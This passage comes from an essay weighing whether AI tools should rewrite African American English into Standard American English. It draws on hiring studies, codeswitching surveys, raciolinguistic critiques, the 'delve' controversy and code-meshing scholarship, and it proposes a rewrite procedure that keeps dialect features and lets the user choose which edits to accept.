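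Evidence from actual hiring is more about names than grammar. In *McCluney talks racial code switching*, a report of a talk in the student newspaper The Heights, McCluney describes a colleague's study in which Black and Asian job applicants who "whitened" their names and résumés were twice as likely to get a callback. A callback matters more to an applicant than a stranger's rating does, but most résumés consist of headings and fragments, which leave little room for dialect. *Dialect on Trial*, a study of how people perceive AAE and mainstream English, cites earlier research showing that listeners assign voices to racial categories and that this can harm AAE speakers socially, politically and economically. It seems fairly safe to conclude that many gatekeepers penalise signs of Blackness and that dialect can be one of them. It is much less clear how much an applicant gains by changing only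 the dialect of an email.

### Rewritten emails in a simulated office

The most direct evidence that rewriting helps at all comes from HR Simulator, a game in which Nguyen and colleagues had people play a human resources officer. They analysed more than 600 emails by humans and models. Across the five scenarios, human emails passed 23.5% of the time, about as often as emails from three weaker models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which passed between 22% and 28% of the time. Emails from Qwen 3 passed 48% of the time and those from Kimi K2 54%.

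In most cases, a model's rewrite of a human email did better than the original, and often better than an email the same model wrote alone. The gain over the model alone was 25% for Kimi K2 in a scenario about two marketing employees who had stopped cooperating, and 55% for Qwen 3 in one about a senior engineer who couldn't say why he was unhappy. The weaker models' rewrites gained even more in the private-office scenario. These results are fair evidence for the view that users benefit when a model polishes their words.

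The researchers' explanation gives the models less credit for the gains. They suggest that rewriting may have worked largely because it averaged out two styles that GPT-4o, the judge, disliked. They scored emails from 1 to 7 for tact, meaning how well an email gets its message across without saying more than it should. In the private-office scenario, the emails that GPT-4o ranked highest scored between 3.17 and 3.83. Human emails averaged 3.04, Claude's own 4.28, and Claude's rewrites of human emails 3.89, just above that range. The researchers warn that the advantage may be smaller with other judges.

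The human baseline was also unusual, since some players became curt after failing repeatedly. In the private-office scenario, the judge's instructions gave more weight to whether the employee had accepted the refusal than to what he privately thought. An HR officer who has to work with him for years might weigh the two differently.

The researchers did not vary dialect, which is the biggest gap for this question. The game therefore does not show whether "Please note that the client intake system be down on Fridays" would have done worse than its SAE version. The results support making a message warmer and more formal, which other views of rewriting can also accept.

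HR Simulator compared many judge models and found that larger models agreed with one another more often about which emails passed. The most capable pairs reached about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results may be more informative about future readers than about current managers. If employers let models filter their mail, a user's most important reader may be a model whose preferences other models share, and supporters of this view would presumably tell the user to write for that reader too.

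### What codeswitching costs the person who does it

Critics can accept that codeswitching benefits speakers but object that it also burdens them. McCluney and colleagues themselves warn that it may harm Black employees socially and psychologically and may reinforce White professional standards. In *Some Black workers say if they stopped code switching at work* (Burleigh, 2024), LaFawn Davis, an executive at the jobs site Indeed, says that having to keep in mind who you must be in a given space "chips away at confidence".

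Code-switching is common. World Economic Forum's *Code-switching* (2020) cites a Pew Research finding that 48% of Black college graduates in the US felt a need to change how they talk around people of other races. Threlkeld's *New Survey Data Reveals How Code-Switching Affects Black Employees* reports on a survey that the job site Indeed commissioned in December 2023, in which 34% of Black employees and 12% of White employees said they had code-switched at work. Of the Black employees who had, 39% thought that stopping would hurt their careers.

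The same survey gives only weak support to the claim that codeswitching usually does psychological harm. Among Black respondents, 56% said it had not affected their mental health, 23% said it had done harm, and 21% said it had helped. The reported effects on careers were more favorable, with 31% reporting a benefit such as a promotion or higher pay and 39% reporting no effect. The survey had 1,154 employed respondents of all races, so the figures for Black codeswitchers must come from a small group. People may also misjudge how a habit affects them, and some may not notice that they have it.

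Nitschinsk, Hewett and colleagues (2026), in *Why might members of racially minoritized groups seek anonymity*, examined the burdens more closely in three surveys of about 1,100 people in the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Participants rated statements about codeswitching, such as "I alter the way I speak", and about emotional labour, which means hiding some feelings and faking others. As a measure of burnout, the researchers asked how often contact with people of the other race left participants frustrated or under stress. Black participants reported more of all three when dealing with White people than White participants did when dealing with Black people.

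Black participants who codeswitched more also felt more burned out, but the link was weak in the third survey, with a correlation of 0.14 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Emotional labour correlated with burnout at 0.40, and everyday discrimination at 0.55. These numbers may be unreliable, because their table repeats the averages from the first survey exactly and gives a smaller sample than the text does. The surveys also can't separate cause from effect, since someone who already finds White colleagues exhausting may codeswitch more to get the conversation over with. Even so, the pattern suggests that changing one's words may be a fairly small part of what tires people out, compared with poor treatment and the effort of hiding a reaction to it.

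Not everyone feels that using SAE hides who they are. For *SWITCHIN’ UP*, Roach (2023) interviewed 12 Black professionals with degrees. Three said that AAE felt natural to them, and six used it rarely or never. Codeswitching did not affect how connected they felt to their ethnic identity. Twelve graduates can't represent AAE speakers in general, and people who seldom use the dialect have little to give up. But for some Black users, an SAE rewrite would just tidy up the way they already write.

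### Which costs a writing tool would remove

Supporters of SAE rewrites can reply that if codeswitching is tiring because people have to monitor themselves, a model can do the monitoring. The employee could draft the message in whatever English came most easily, paste it in and send the result, without spending time wondering whether "be" or "ain't" would annoy the manager. This is plausible, especially for someone who writes many emails and finds each one a strain. But the surveys asked about codeswitching in general, so they don't measure how much effort a tool would save.

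The employee would still have to put effort into checking the rewrite, for example to catch a change from "be down on Fridays" to "is down". People who are least sure of SAE have the most to gain from the rewrite, but they may also find it hardest to notice when a fluent sentence has changed their meaning. Teaching the code, as Delpit prefers, has a practical advantage here because someone who knows it can check the model's work.

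A tool that rewrites text also covers only some of what people change when they codeswitch. In the Indeed survey, 65% of Black employees who codeswitched had altered their language or word choice, but 50% had changed their tone of voice, 37% their facial expressions and 32% their hairstyle. An employee whose emails are always in SAE may even feel more pressure to speak it in meetings, where the manager will hear the dialect that the model has been removing.

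Readers often know who the writer is, too. *Exploring Bias in Evaluation of Job Seeker Introductory Emails* describes an experiment in which people with a say in hiring read an email full of grammatical and typing mistakes from someone asking to talk to them. Only the profile photo varied. The writer's ethnicity affected readers' judgments of the writer's competence and how they felt about a meeting. Readers would still have seen the photo if the mistakes had been corrected, and some critics of this view argue that SAE gives racialised speakers little protection in any case.

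In the first survey by Nitschinsk and colleagues, Black participants who codeswitched more were more likely to want their camera off and their name hidden when they expected to talk to a White stranger, but not a Black one. The third survey found such a link for burnout and emotional labour, but not for codeswitching. Participants who wanted anonymity would not get it from an email in Standard American English under their own name.

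A tool could also make codeswitching more frequent. People probably save rewriting for cover letters and complaints when it takes ten minutes, but if it takes two seconds, they may also rewrite routine notes to colleagues, who may come to expect it. Each user would still have a good reason to accept the SAE version, because one employee who refuses it will not change what the office expects. But the designers of a widely used model choose a default that affects a great many messages, so they have some influence over the kind of English that readers get used to and keep rewarding.

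## The view that professional rewriting ranks people by their speech

Critics argue that designers who make SAE the default for professional rewrites are ranking people, even if they have nothing against AAE and want to help users get interviews. In the critics' view, the designers treat one group's English as the sound of competence and leave everybody else to match it. Some critics also doubt that matching it works, because they expect a manager who thinks little of Black employees to keep finding fault with them after the grammar has changed.

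### How institutions maintain a standard

Much of this criticism draws on *English with an Accent*, the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green's book about language discrimination in the United States. She argues that powerful institutions impose and maintain standard language ideology. Ugwuanyi (2026) uses her term for this ideology, the "myth of the standard language", in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. Since nobody speaks the idealised standard, a listener can find fault with almost anyone's English, and people with authority decide whose faults count.

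In Lippi-Green's account, schools, the media, employers and courts all help rank people by their speech. Teachers and commentators tell English speakers that their language is so difficult that they need expert guidance. They promise people who conform that employers will hire them, and warn those who don't that nobody important will take them seriously. No one has to intend the ranking. A teacher can correct "be" because employers dislike it, and an employer can dislike it because schools teach people not to write it. A chatbot that offers to make a message professional can easily become part of this system, since it provides expert guidance and implies that following it will bring the same rewards.

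Research reviewed in *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) also distinguishes a standard language from an ordinary convention by its institutional enforcement. Conventions about how to text a friend change all the time, and no exam board enforces them. The review also gives a reason why language models favour standard varieties. Universal schooling and mass literacy produced the huge quantity of fairly uniform text that developers needed to build statistical models of language. But Platzgummer and colleagues leave open whether the models will make everyone's English more standard. More people regard a standard as the best language than use it, so the models might reinforce other forms if people use those more often.

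### The argument against "appropriateness"

Delpit wanted teachers to respect Black students' home language and also teach them SAE. In *Undoing Appropriateness*, an article on language education, Flores and Rosa (2015) call this approach additive and contrast it with a subtractive one, which tries to replace the home language. They agree that the subtractive approach is worse, but they object to an idea they find in both, that standard English is a definite set of forms appropriate to school and work.

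They illustrate how widely people share this idea with the dispute over Ebonics, another name for AAE, in Oakland, California. In the mid-1990s the city's school board declared AAE a legitimate and distinct language that teachers should validate while students learned Standard English. Many people were furious because they thought the board planned to teach AAE, while linguists defended the resolution. But both sides assumed that Standard English was an objective thing that gave people access to mainstream society.

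The argument of Flores and Rosa concerns racialised speakers, meaning people whom a society has sorted into a subordinate race. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Additive teaching treats Standard English as a set of forms that anyone can learn and use.
2. It assumes that listeners who hear racialised speakers use these forms will recognise them and judge the speakers accordingly.
3. But racial beliefs shape what listeners hear, so they can hear racialised speakers as deficient even when those speakers use standard forms.
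4. The same listeners accept departures from the standard by privileged white speakers.
5. Changing the speakers' forms therefore cannot remove the judgement. People have to change how listeners hear, and the racial hierarchy that taught them to hear that way.

Flores and Rosa call the source of these judgements the "white listening subject". They mean a way of perceiving that an institution can also have, not a particular white person. One of their examples is a state language proficiency exam. Tamara, a high school student born in the Bronx to Mexican parents, kept failing it and so had spent her school years classified as an English learner. Yet she gave a researcher a fluent interview in English and explained how she chose between English and Spanish to suit her listener.

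However, an interview and an exam test different things, and Tamara may have struggled with academic reading or writing. Flores and Rosa anticipate this objection and point out that her Spanish class at school helped her prepare a speech for church, so home and school language are less separate than the objection implies. That is a fair point about Spanish, but it doesn't show that the exam measured her English inaccurately. Their claim that people would have admired a privileged white student with the same abilities is plausible, but they don't test it.

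The case of Estela, a doctoral student in Spanish literature, is more persuasive. She was a second-generation Mexican American from Texas who grew up with both languages. Her professors called her Spanish "limited" and ranked it below that of English speakers who had learned Spanish later, but they could give few details when researchers pressed them. Most agreed that her written Spanish was quite competent. This matters for rewriting because they seem to have judged her writing much less harshly than her speech.

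The example closest to AAE comes from H. Samy Alim's research in a mostly African American high school in the San Francisco Bay Area. A teacher told him she wanted to stop her students from saying "he was, she was". Alim suggested she meant "they was", an AAE construction. She agreed, but then also complained about "she was", which is ordinary SAE. She had apparently heard so much AAE from these students, or expected to, that she counted a standard form against them. But she is only one teacher, and she may just have been confused about grammar.

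### How much the premise has to carry

The whole argument depends on the claim that listeners hear racialised speakers as deficient even when they use standard forms. This could mean that standard forms don't guarantee a fair judgement or, more strongly, that they make no difference to it. Flores and Rosa move between these two readings. They write that altering one's speech "might do very little" to change listeners' perspectives, but also that listeners hear deviance regardless of how well speakers imitate the speech held up as a model.

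The cases support the weak version. They are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, but a few are enough to show that standard forms are no guarantee. The weak version is also enough for the article's main conclusion, that teaching people SAE won't by itself end racial inequality. A critic would need something much closer to the strong version to show that an SAE rewrite is useless to the employee with the broken intake system. The codeswitching experiments count against that, since participants rated a Black coworker as more professional when they had adjusted to White norms. But the experiments didn't include a White coworker, so the adjustment may have narrowed the gap without closing it.

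A better test would give readers the same SAE email under names that suggest a Black or a white writer, and do the same with an AAE email. The weak version is right if the Black writer does worse in SAE than the white writer, and the strong version is right if the Black writer also does no better in SAE than in AAE. The experiment that varied only the job seeker's photo is fairly close to this, but its email was full of mistakes, so it doesn't show how readers would have treated correct SAE.

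Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, repeat the premise that marginalised people can face linguistic bias even when they use SAE. They cite the same article by Alim that supplied the example of the teacher who objected to "she was", so the two papers making the claim are not independent evidence for it.

The argument also does less damage to Delpit's position than it first appears. Flores and Rosa take her to presume that people who use the "codes of power" will gain access to good jobs and institutions. But in the passage they quote, she says that success is "predicated upon" acquiring the culture of those in power, which means the codes are necessary but doesn't mean they are enough. A Black graduate who writes flawless SAE and still gets no interviews is therefore not a counterexample to her claim. White people who ignore the codes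 and prosper show that the codes aren't necessary for white people, but the article doesn't show that Black applicants do as well without the codes as with them.

### Harm to the speaker

April Baker-Bell, a scholar of language and literacy education, is more concerned with how being told to use SAE affects students than with whether using it benefits them. In *Linguistic Justice* (2020) she argues that anti-Black racism works partly through language. When teachers tell Black students to replace their language with the white mainstream variety, the students learn to think less of their language and of themselves. She criticizes teachers who kindly tell Black students that their language is fine at home for the same reason. Smith and colleagues cite separate research in which Black students who spoke AAE felt compelled to adopt SAE and the beliefs about language that came with it. This affected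 how they expressed their identity, how they did at school and how they saw themselves.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to rewriting. A pupil must attend school and may hear corrections for twelve years, while the employee asked for help with one message and can ignore the result. But someone who pastes every email into a chatbot may have their dialect removed several times a day, without the kind of explanation Martha Demientieff gave her class.

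A tool that changes people's accents has drawn a similar objection. Rosa and Flores (2023), in *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, discuss an app that alters call-centre workers' accents as they speak, so that someone in the Philippines might sound like someone from Kansas. They argue that its designers mistook a problem of economic and colonial history for a mismatch of sounds. In their view, customers no longer have to deal with an unfamiliar accent, but the workers' position hardly improves. Rosa and Flores give no figures on pay or treatment, and a worker who gets less abuse from callers might well disagree. An employer would probably decide whether workers used the app, whereas the agency employee chose to open a chatbot.

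Rosa and Flores use Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*, to separate race from class. Eliza learns to speak like a duchess, and her new accent gets her into elite society, but her swearing and her choice of topics still give her away. Rosa and Flores argue that her whiteness made this limited access possible, because people heard her as speaking a legitimate language wrongly, while they treat racialised groups as having no legitimate language at all. Rosa and Flores point to the tests that Los Angeles schools used to pick pupils for extra instruction in mainstream English. The schools had separate lists of "African American", "Hawaiian American" and "Mexican American" features, and a white pupil with a strong working-class dialect would not have been a target. This is good evidence that the schools sorted pupils by race as well as by grammar, but it doesn't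 show how a reader will respond to an email that contains none of the listed features.

### The critique applied to language models

Smith and colleagues describe four mechanisms, taken from sociolinguistics, by which language models harm speakers of less prestigious varieties: legitimation, stereotyping, appropriation and erasure. They say little about rewriting, except that models remove dialect features when they paraphrase. But each mechanism has a fairly clear counterpart in a request to sound professional.

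Legitimation is the process by which people come to accept some forms as authoritative and others as deficient. When an employee types "make this sound professional" and the model replaces "be down" with "is usually unavailable", the change implies that the AAE form is less professional, even though the model doesn't say so. Smith and colleagues suspect that people will be especially ready to accept this judgment from a machine, since research on other kinds of automation has found that users rely on it too much. This is a prediction about rewriting, not a finding. They also describe "digital code switching", in which people switch to SAE because a model understands their dialect poorly. For example, an employee who has once seen the model change "be down on Fridays" to "is down" may start drafting in SAE to be safe.

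Stereotyping is a risk when the employee asks the model to keep the dialect. The model might return "Yo, that intake system be trippin every Friday", which uses habitual "be" correctly but is unsuitable as a report to a manager. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, native speakers of less prestigious varieties found demeaning content more often in ChatGPT's imitations of their English than in its responses to standard varieties. ChatGPT was replying to messages in that study, not revising them, so a rewrite that stays close to the user's own sentence may be less likely to demean the user's dialect.

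Appropriation means that outsiders take a community's language and profit from it while the community gets neither credit nor control. The term applies least well to the employee, who is asking for help with their own English. Appropriation is easier to see when the employee's request is compared with someone else's. Smith and colleagues describe a "Gen Z Translator" built on ChatGPT that often produces AAE and presents it as Gen Z slang. A marketing assistant could therefore use a model to add "be" to a slogan because it sounds youthful, while the employee's model removes the same form from a memo because it sounds unprofessional.

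Erasure means pushing forms of language out of view, and can also mean ignoring facts that don't fit a belief. The careless rewrite "The intake system is down" is a small example of ignoring facts, since it replaces "be" as if it were a failed attempt at "is". Developers could prevent caricature by having a model write only SAE, but then an employee who wants the AAE kept couldn't get it from the model.

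Smith and colleagues accept that these dangers call for conflicting responses, and conclude that no single behaviour is correct for a general chatbot. They object that a few companies decide while speakers of the dialects rarely have a say. They recommend that developers test models for harms to particular varieties, that funders support speakers who build their own datasets and models, and that companies share control. These proposals are sensible, but a developer who adopted all of them would still have to choose what the model does with "be" in the meantime.

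### Prestige and the word "delve"

If forms had prestige of their own, a formal word would keep its standing whoever used it. The word "delve" is a rough test, because it is correct, bookish English that fell out of favour within about a year. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that he had received an email proposing a project and took the word "delve" in it as a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. The post had more than 17 million views, and many of the angriest replies came from Nigerians. Some said that they had learned such words at school. Elnathan John recalled that schools had flogged many of them for using the vernacular. Nigerians who had been made to use formal English in class now found that it made their writing look machine-generated.

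Days later, Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that "delve" had come from Africa. AI companies hire people, many of them in African countries, to write and rate sample answers during training. Hern wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, so these workers could have passed it on. He called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI. Ugwuanyi thinks the phrase reveals the hierarchy Hern meant to criticise, since it implies that it is bad for a machine to sound African. Hern could also have been sympathising with people whose English had become a reason to suspect them.

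Ugwuanyi checked the word in a large corpus of online news. "Delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. The rise fits the spread of ChatGPT, released in late 2022. The phrase was most frequent in parts of Asia, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the corpus doesn't support Hern's claim.

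Ugwuanyi's check doesn't refute the claim either. Hern compared Nigeria with England and the US, and Nigeria could rank below India and still be well above both. Ugwuanyi doesn't report the country figures that would settle this. The corpus also consists of news, while Hern was writing about business English, and Ugwuanyi describes the check as brief. The check does show that "delve" isn't peculiarly African, so people who treat it as a Nigerian habit are wrong.

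Ugwuanyi also thinks that critics singled out "delve" for ideological reasons, since it ranked only ninth in one list of ChatGPT's most common words and thirty-sixth in another. A more mundane explanation is that a rare word is much easier to notice when its frequency suddenly triples. "Explore" topped the first list, but people used it constantly before ChatGPT, so it is a poor clue that ChatGPT wrote a text.

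The episode supports part of the critics' claim about prestige. "Delve" kept its spelling and meaning but lost standing when readers began to associate it with a different sort of writer. Indexicality generally works this way, which makes it hard to believe that professional phrases have fixed value. The episode gives less support to the claim that listeners judge the speaker's race whatever forms the speaker uses. A reader who deletes every email containing "delve" is reacting to a form, and would delete an American's email too. The habit does more harm to Nigerians if they use the word more often than others do, a comparison the corpus check leaves out. It also does more harm if readers forgive the word in an email from someone called Graham but not in one from Lagos, which nobody in the dispute tested.

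### Polished prose as a sign of AI

The change that affected one word may also be affecting a whole style of writing. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) studies how people decide that a text is AI-generated. It uses 74 surveys from high school and college students in Vermont, and 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had put on pages to mark them as AI-written, about half of them with a stated reason. Over 90% of the students thought they could tell at least sometimes, but they disagreed about the signs, which included fancy words, plain words, mistakes and the absence of mistakes.

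The students also thought AI writing was neutral and unemotional, while the editors thought it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues explain this difference by saying that both groups were noticing writing that was wrong for its context, since friends expect each other to care and encyclopedia readers expect neutrality. Some students made the same point when they complained of formal structure in an informal conversation.

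"Please note that the client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays" may therefore look normal in a report to the board but suspicious in a note to a colleague who knows how the employee usually writes. This is a problem for the view that a rewrite should give users the English that readers reward. Readers who learn to hear polished SAE as machine writing may stop rewarding it, or may reward it only from people they already expect to write that way. The study doesn't test the second possibility, because it did not vary the writer's race or dialect. It also wasn't designed to check whether the accusations were correct.

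It does show a register forming, in Agha's sense. Wikipedia editors compiled their observations into an essay on the signs of AI writing, and other editors then cited the essay when they tagged pages. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of tagging reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%, while the share that cited an outside authority, such as the essay or a noticeboard, rose above 80%. Three editors placed 70% of the tags, so the early pattern is largely theirs, although other editors later moved the same way. A popular tool based on the essay now strips the listed features from text, and writers can use it on messages that another program has made sound professional.

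Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange in which one person answers a reasonable point with "this feels very chatgpt". Several students thought the speaker wanted to shut the other person down. A reader who already doubts a Black or Nigerian writer's ability could accuse the writer of using ChatGPT for the same purpose, and the accusation would be hard to answer because the writer's good English would be the evidence against them.

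### What to send today

Suppose the employee has to apply for the supervisor's post by Friday. The critique explains why the agency may judge the application unfairly, but the employee can't reform the agency by then. As with the cover letter, advice that ignores what employers reward now would hurt the employee's chances.

Flores and Rosa answer that they are not telling anyone to avoid SAE. They say they are not addressing whether people should adopt it out of necessity or to cope, and they question only whether teaching it can overcome racial inequality. They also discuss the writer Gloria Anzaldúa, who mixed languages because she knew readers would see her race however she wrote, but they don't require everyone to do the same. So they need not disagree with someone who recommends the SAE version of Friday's application.

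They disagree about where the effort should go. An applicant can change only the application, but the companies that make language models can also affect how people read. If the manager uses a model to summarise incoming mail, the summary could include the fact that the intake system fails every Friday without describing the writer as careless. This would follow from Flores and Rosa's call to examine the listener as well as the speaker, and would require nothing more of the employee. It wouldn't help with a manager who reads the original and dislikes it, so in the meantime the employee would still have to change the message or risk that reaction. A critic could accept the SAE version for that reason and still object if the model's reply described "be" as a mistake or didn't mention that the employee could keep it.

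## The view that a text can become more formal and keep its dialect

Someone can object to ranking dialects and still want the employee's message to read like office English. These aims are compatible if formality, clarity and dialect are partly separate. A model could then make the intake message more businesslike without removing "be", show the employee what a further edit would change, and let them decide whether to make it. This view draws on a resolution that American writing teachers passed in 1974 and on later arguments for code-meshing, which means combining features of a home dialect and the standard variety in one formal text.

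### The 1974 resolution

In April 1974 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an association of college writing teachers, voted 79 to 20 to affirm students' right to "their own patterns and varieties of language". Because the leadership expected controversy, a committee wrote the long background statement included in CCCC's *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974). That November, CCCC's parent organisation, the National Council of Teachers of English, passed its own resolution, which describes a dialect as expressing family and community identity (NCTE, 1974). CCCC reaffirmed its statement in 2003 and 2014.

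The committee argued that writers have to learn spelling and punctuation whatever their dialect, and that they can be exact or sloppy in any dialect. It especially objected to teachers who approved sloppy writing in correct school English and condemned thoughtful writing in less prestigious dialects. By that standard, "The intake system is down" is worse writing than the employee's original.

However, the committee held that dialects differ only in surface features that don't affect meaning, and it gave "he be" as one dialect's equivalent of "he is". Green's account of habitual "be" contradicts this, and the careless rewrite rests on the same mistake. A reviser can change the dialect and keep the meaning only by knowing what the dialect's forms mean.

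The committee also conceded a place for Edited American English, the variety of newspapers and most books. It expected speakers of minority dialects to use it in formal situations, and it told teachers to warn students whose future jobs would demand it. It also pointed out that other people can edit a writer's prose. A magazine for ham radio operators, for example, had offered to "pretty up the words" of any reader with a good project to describe. A chatbot that returns SAE provides much the same service, so supporters of SAE rewrites could cite the 1974 statement too. But they would have to leave out its longer-term aim of changing what employers demand by changing the attitudes of students who would later do the hiring.

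### Code-meshing in published prose

The writing scholar Vershawn Ashanti Young wants dialect in the formal texts where the committee expected Edited American English. Many teachers of codeswitching have students compare home grammar with school grammar and translate one into the other. In *Nah, We Straight*, Young (2009) compares this to legal segregation, under which courts called the races equal and allowed states to keep them apart. He doesn't accuse the teachers of intending racism. The comparison is harsh, since no law forbids AAE in an office memo, but it shows a weakness in the idea that each dialect is fine in its own place. The dialects are treated unequally if SAE is the one for every school and employer and AAE is the one for home.

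One of Young's examples of code-meshing is the linguist Geneva Smitherman's foreword to *Spoken Soul*, a book about Black English. Smitherman describes the book's prose as rich and powerful, and "funky and bold when it bees necessary". Young explains "bees" as an emphatic form of the AAE verb "be". In the same sentence, Smitherman uses the standard "is" for the prose's lasting quality and "bees" for what the authors do when an occasion calls for it, which fits the habitual meaning. Replacing "bees" with "is" would make the sentence more conventional but no clearer, and would remove a small example of the boldness she is praising.

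Young also argues in AAE himself. *Should Writer's Use They Own English?* is his reply to the critic Stanley Fish, complete with citations and a bibliography. The essay shows that a writer can conduct a scholarly argument in AAE, but not that AAE can sound formal, because Young chose a chatty tone and calls Fish "my man Stan". His other examples of code-meshing include a senator's abbreviated tweets and a newspaper columnist's use of "punking". Readers forgive abbreviations and borrowed slang more easily than habitual "be", so these examples are weak evidence of how a manager would react to the employee's grammar.

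The linguist Suresh Canagarajah came to code-meshing through his teaching. The composition scholar Peter Elbow had proposed that students draft in their own varieties and then edit the final copy into standard English, with a copy editor's help if necessary. A model that turns a draft into SAE does the copy editor's job. Canagarajah (2006) found that minority students were reluctant to hold back their own English even temporarily, and that some covertly brought it into formal assignments. He also worried that students whose dialect is always edited out of the final copy will come to see it as a collection of errors.

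Canagarajah's alternative requires "more, not less" of these students, since they have to master the standard variety and also learn where their own will be effective. His model text is an article by Smitherman on the history of the 1974 resolution, which she had helped to draft. The article is about thirty pages long, nearly all in conventional academic English. It has little AAE in the opening and most in the middle, where Smitherman recounts the arguments over the resolution. The most conspicuous AAE grammar is in a remark she once made to a fellow activist. In Canagarajah's reading, she earns the reader's respect before she introduces the dialect, and the story around it makes readers less likely to criticize it.

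This is a good account of how one writer did it, but the employee can't do the same. Smitherman had thirty pages and a scholarly reputation, and her readers could see that she had chosen each form. The employee's manager will see one sentence and may take its fourth word, "be", as a sign of ignorance. Smitherman also often used AAE to make formal prose livelier, whereas the employee would be asking for a sentence in AAE to become more formal. The published examples make that seem possible, but sermons and other formal speech in AAE are closer precedents.

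### A procedure for the rewrite

A model following this view would work roughly as follows:

1. Identify the intended reader from the request or the conversation, and ask only if the answer would change the rewrite.
2. Correct spelling and typing errors, and leave regular features of the dialect alone.
3. Raise the formality through structure and vocabulary, without adding facts or new dialect features.
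4. Show which dialect features remain, what a further edit would put in their place, and what the edit would do to the meaning.
5. Let the user accept or refuse each of these edits.

Errors are hard to separate from dialect because the same form can be either. "He miss the bus yesterday" may be AAE or a typo, and "She so calm" may be AAE or the work of someone still learning English. Human readers have tried to separate the two in professional writing. *Writing Differences in Teacher Performance Assessments*, a study of 32 commentaries by teachers seeking national certification, coded features of African American Language separately from other errors and found that the dialect features were less common.

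Some unusual forms are the writer's own deliberate inventions. Canagarajah describes a Malaysian student who kept writing "can able to" in her essays. Her teacher, Min-Zhan Lu, learned that the student had coined the phrase on purpose, to express being able to act in spite of outside constraints. A model can't ask users about every unusual form, but when a form's meaning is unclear, the model should keep it and point it out to the user.

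The ban on new dialect features is meant to prevent caricature. The guidelines for human judges in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describe one kind, in which a text uses many dialect features together in a way that no real speaker would. Whether current models can avoid this is separate from whether they should try.

The employee's message was "The intake system be down on Fridays, and ain't nobody told the clients." It has no typing errors, and the manager who reads it may forward it. To make it more formal, the model could add the subject line "Client intake system on Fridays" and write "The client intake system be unavailable on Fridays, and didn't nobody notify the clients." It would then list the remaining choices.

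| Form in the rewrite | Possible further edit | What the edit would do |
|---|---|---|
| "be unavailable" | "is usually unavailable" | Keeps the meaning that the fault recurs, as long as "usually" stays |
| "didn't nobody notify" | "no one has notified" | Loses some of the emphasis on "not a single person", and makes it explicit that the clients still don't know |

Even this rewrite changes the dialect slightly, because it replaces the informal "ain't" with "didn't", which commits the employee to only one of the meanings of "ain't". The model should tell the employee about that change too.

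The employee might accept one edit and refuse the other, which would give the code-meshed sentence "The client intake system is usually unavailable on Fridays, and didn't nobody notify the clients." The fault is described in SAE and the complaint in AAE, so the dialect appears where the emphasis matters most. A model that offered only two finished versions, one in each dialect, would hide this option and reproduce the separation that Young objects to.

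### Readers who penalise the result

Some readers will mark the message down however well the model rewrites it. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, have unusually good evidence of this because the readers didn't know they were in a study. The researchers took three old essays from a writing exam that university students in Georgia had to pass: one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had earned a high pass. They corrected all the surface errors, then made three versions of each essay by inserting eight features typical of AAE, eight errors typical of English learners, or eight errors typical of SAE writers, such as misspellings and comma splices. The exam's regular raters graded these along with real students' essays, producing 358 usable ratings.

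The odds of failing (failures divided by passes) were 6.1 times higher with AAE features than with SAE errors for the middle essay, and 9.1 times higher for the best essay. The AAE versions also did worse than the learner versions at all three levels. A large ratio can come from a low starting point, so these ratios don't mean that most of the AAE essays failed. The published figures imply that the best essay with AAE features had slightly higher odds of failing than the worst essay with SAE errors, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Even so, good structure and content apparently did little to protect a writer whose grammar showed AAE features.

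The raters were judging students' command of academic writing, so a manager who wants to know about a broken system may be more forgiving. Johnson and VanBrackle also concede that a misplaced comma may bother people less than an unfamiliar verb. They doubt this explains the result, because the raters treated the learners' errors more leniently. The explanation hardly matters to a job applicant. The study also cites research in which business readers reacted most strongly to errors associated with nonstandard dialects and worried that such writing would make the company look uneducated.

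Fish thinks students have no right to a language that leaves them "vulnerable to prejudice". Young answers that the fault lies in other people's attitudes, and that "Black English dont make it own-self oppressed". He is right about who is to blame, but an applicant can still lose the interview because of that prejudice, so his reply doesn't help much in deciding which verb to use.

The better reply is that the procedure leaves users to decide whether to send the AAE version and gives them the information they need to do so, which a single automatic SAE version doesn't. It also addresses a worry that favoured SAE as the default, that users might not notice forms an SAE reader would object to. The model lists those forms and can add that some readers take them for mistakes. For a cover letter to a stranger, it would be sensible to put a complete SAE version next to the AAE one, since an applicant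 in a hurry may copy the first text they see and skip the notes.

### Choosing under unequal penalties

Letting the user decide can sound fairer than it is. If the employee picks SAE because the manager would think less of "be", the choice is hardly free. A white colleague who grew up with SAE can write to the same manager without giving anything up. Letting the employee choose could even make the inequality look respectable, because the employee has accepted the edit that prejudice made necessary.

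Young gives two reasons why writers have less choice than people assume. First, he compares dialect to a foreign accent and suggests that a person's first variety keeps breaking through into the second, so that for some people separating them is "virtually impossible". This matters less once a model can produce SAE on request, but no rewriting tool can remove the second problem, which is that speakers are penalised whichever variety they use. Young argues that Black speakers who drop AAE sound affected and overformal to their critics, and that those who keep it sound ignorant or militant. In *Writing Towards Liberation*, by Franz, Charity Hudley and colleagues, a former student called Damarius describes something similar. Classmates at his specialised high school shunned him for using too much slang, and friends at his regular school accused him of "sounding white".

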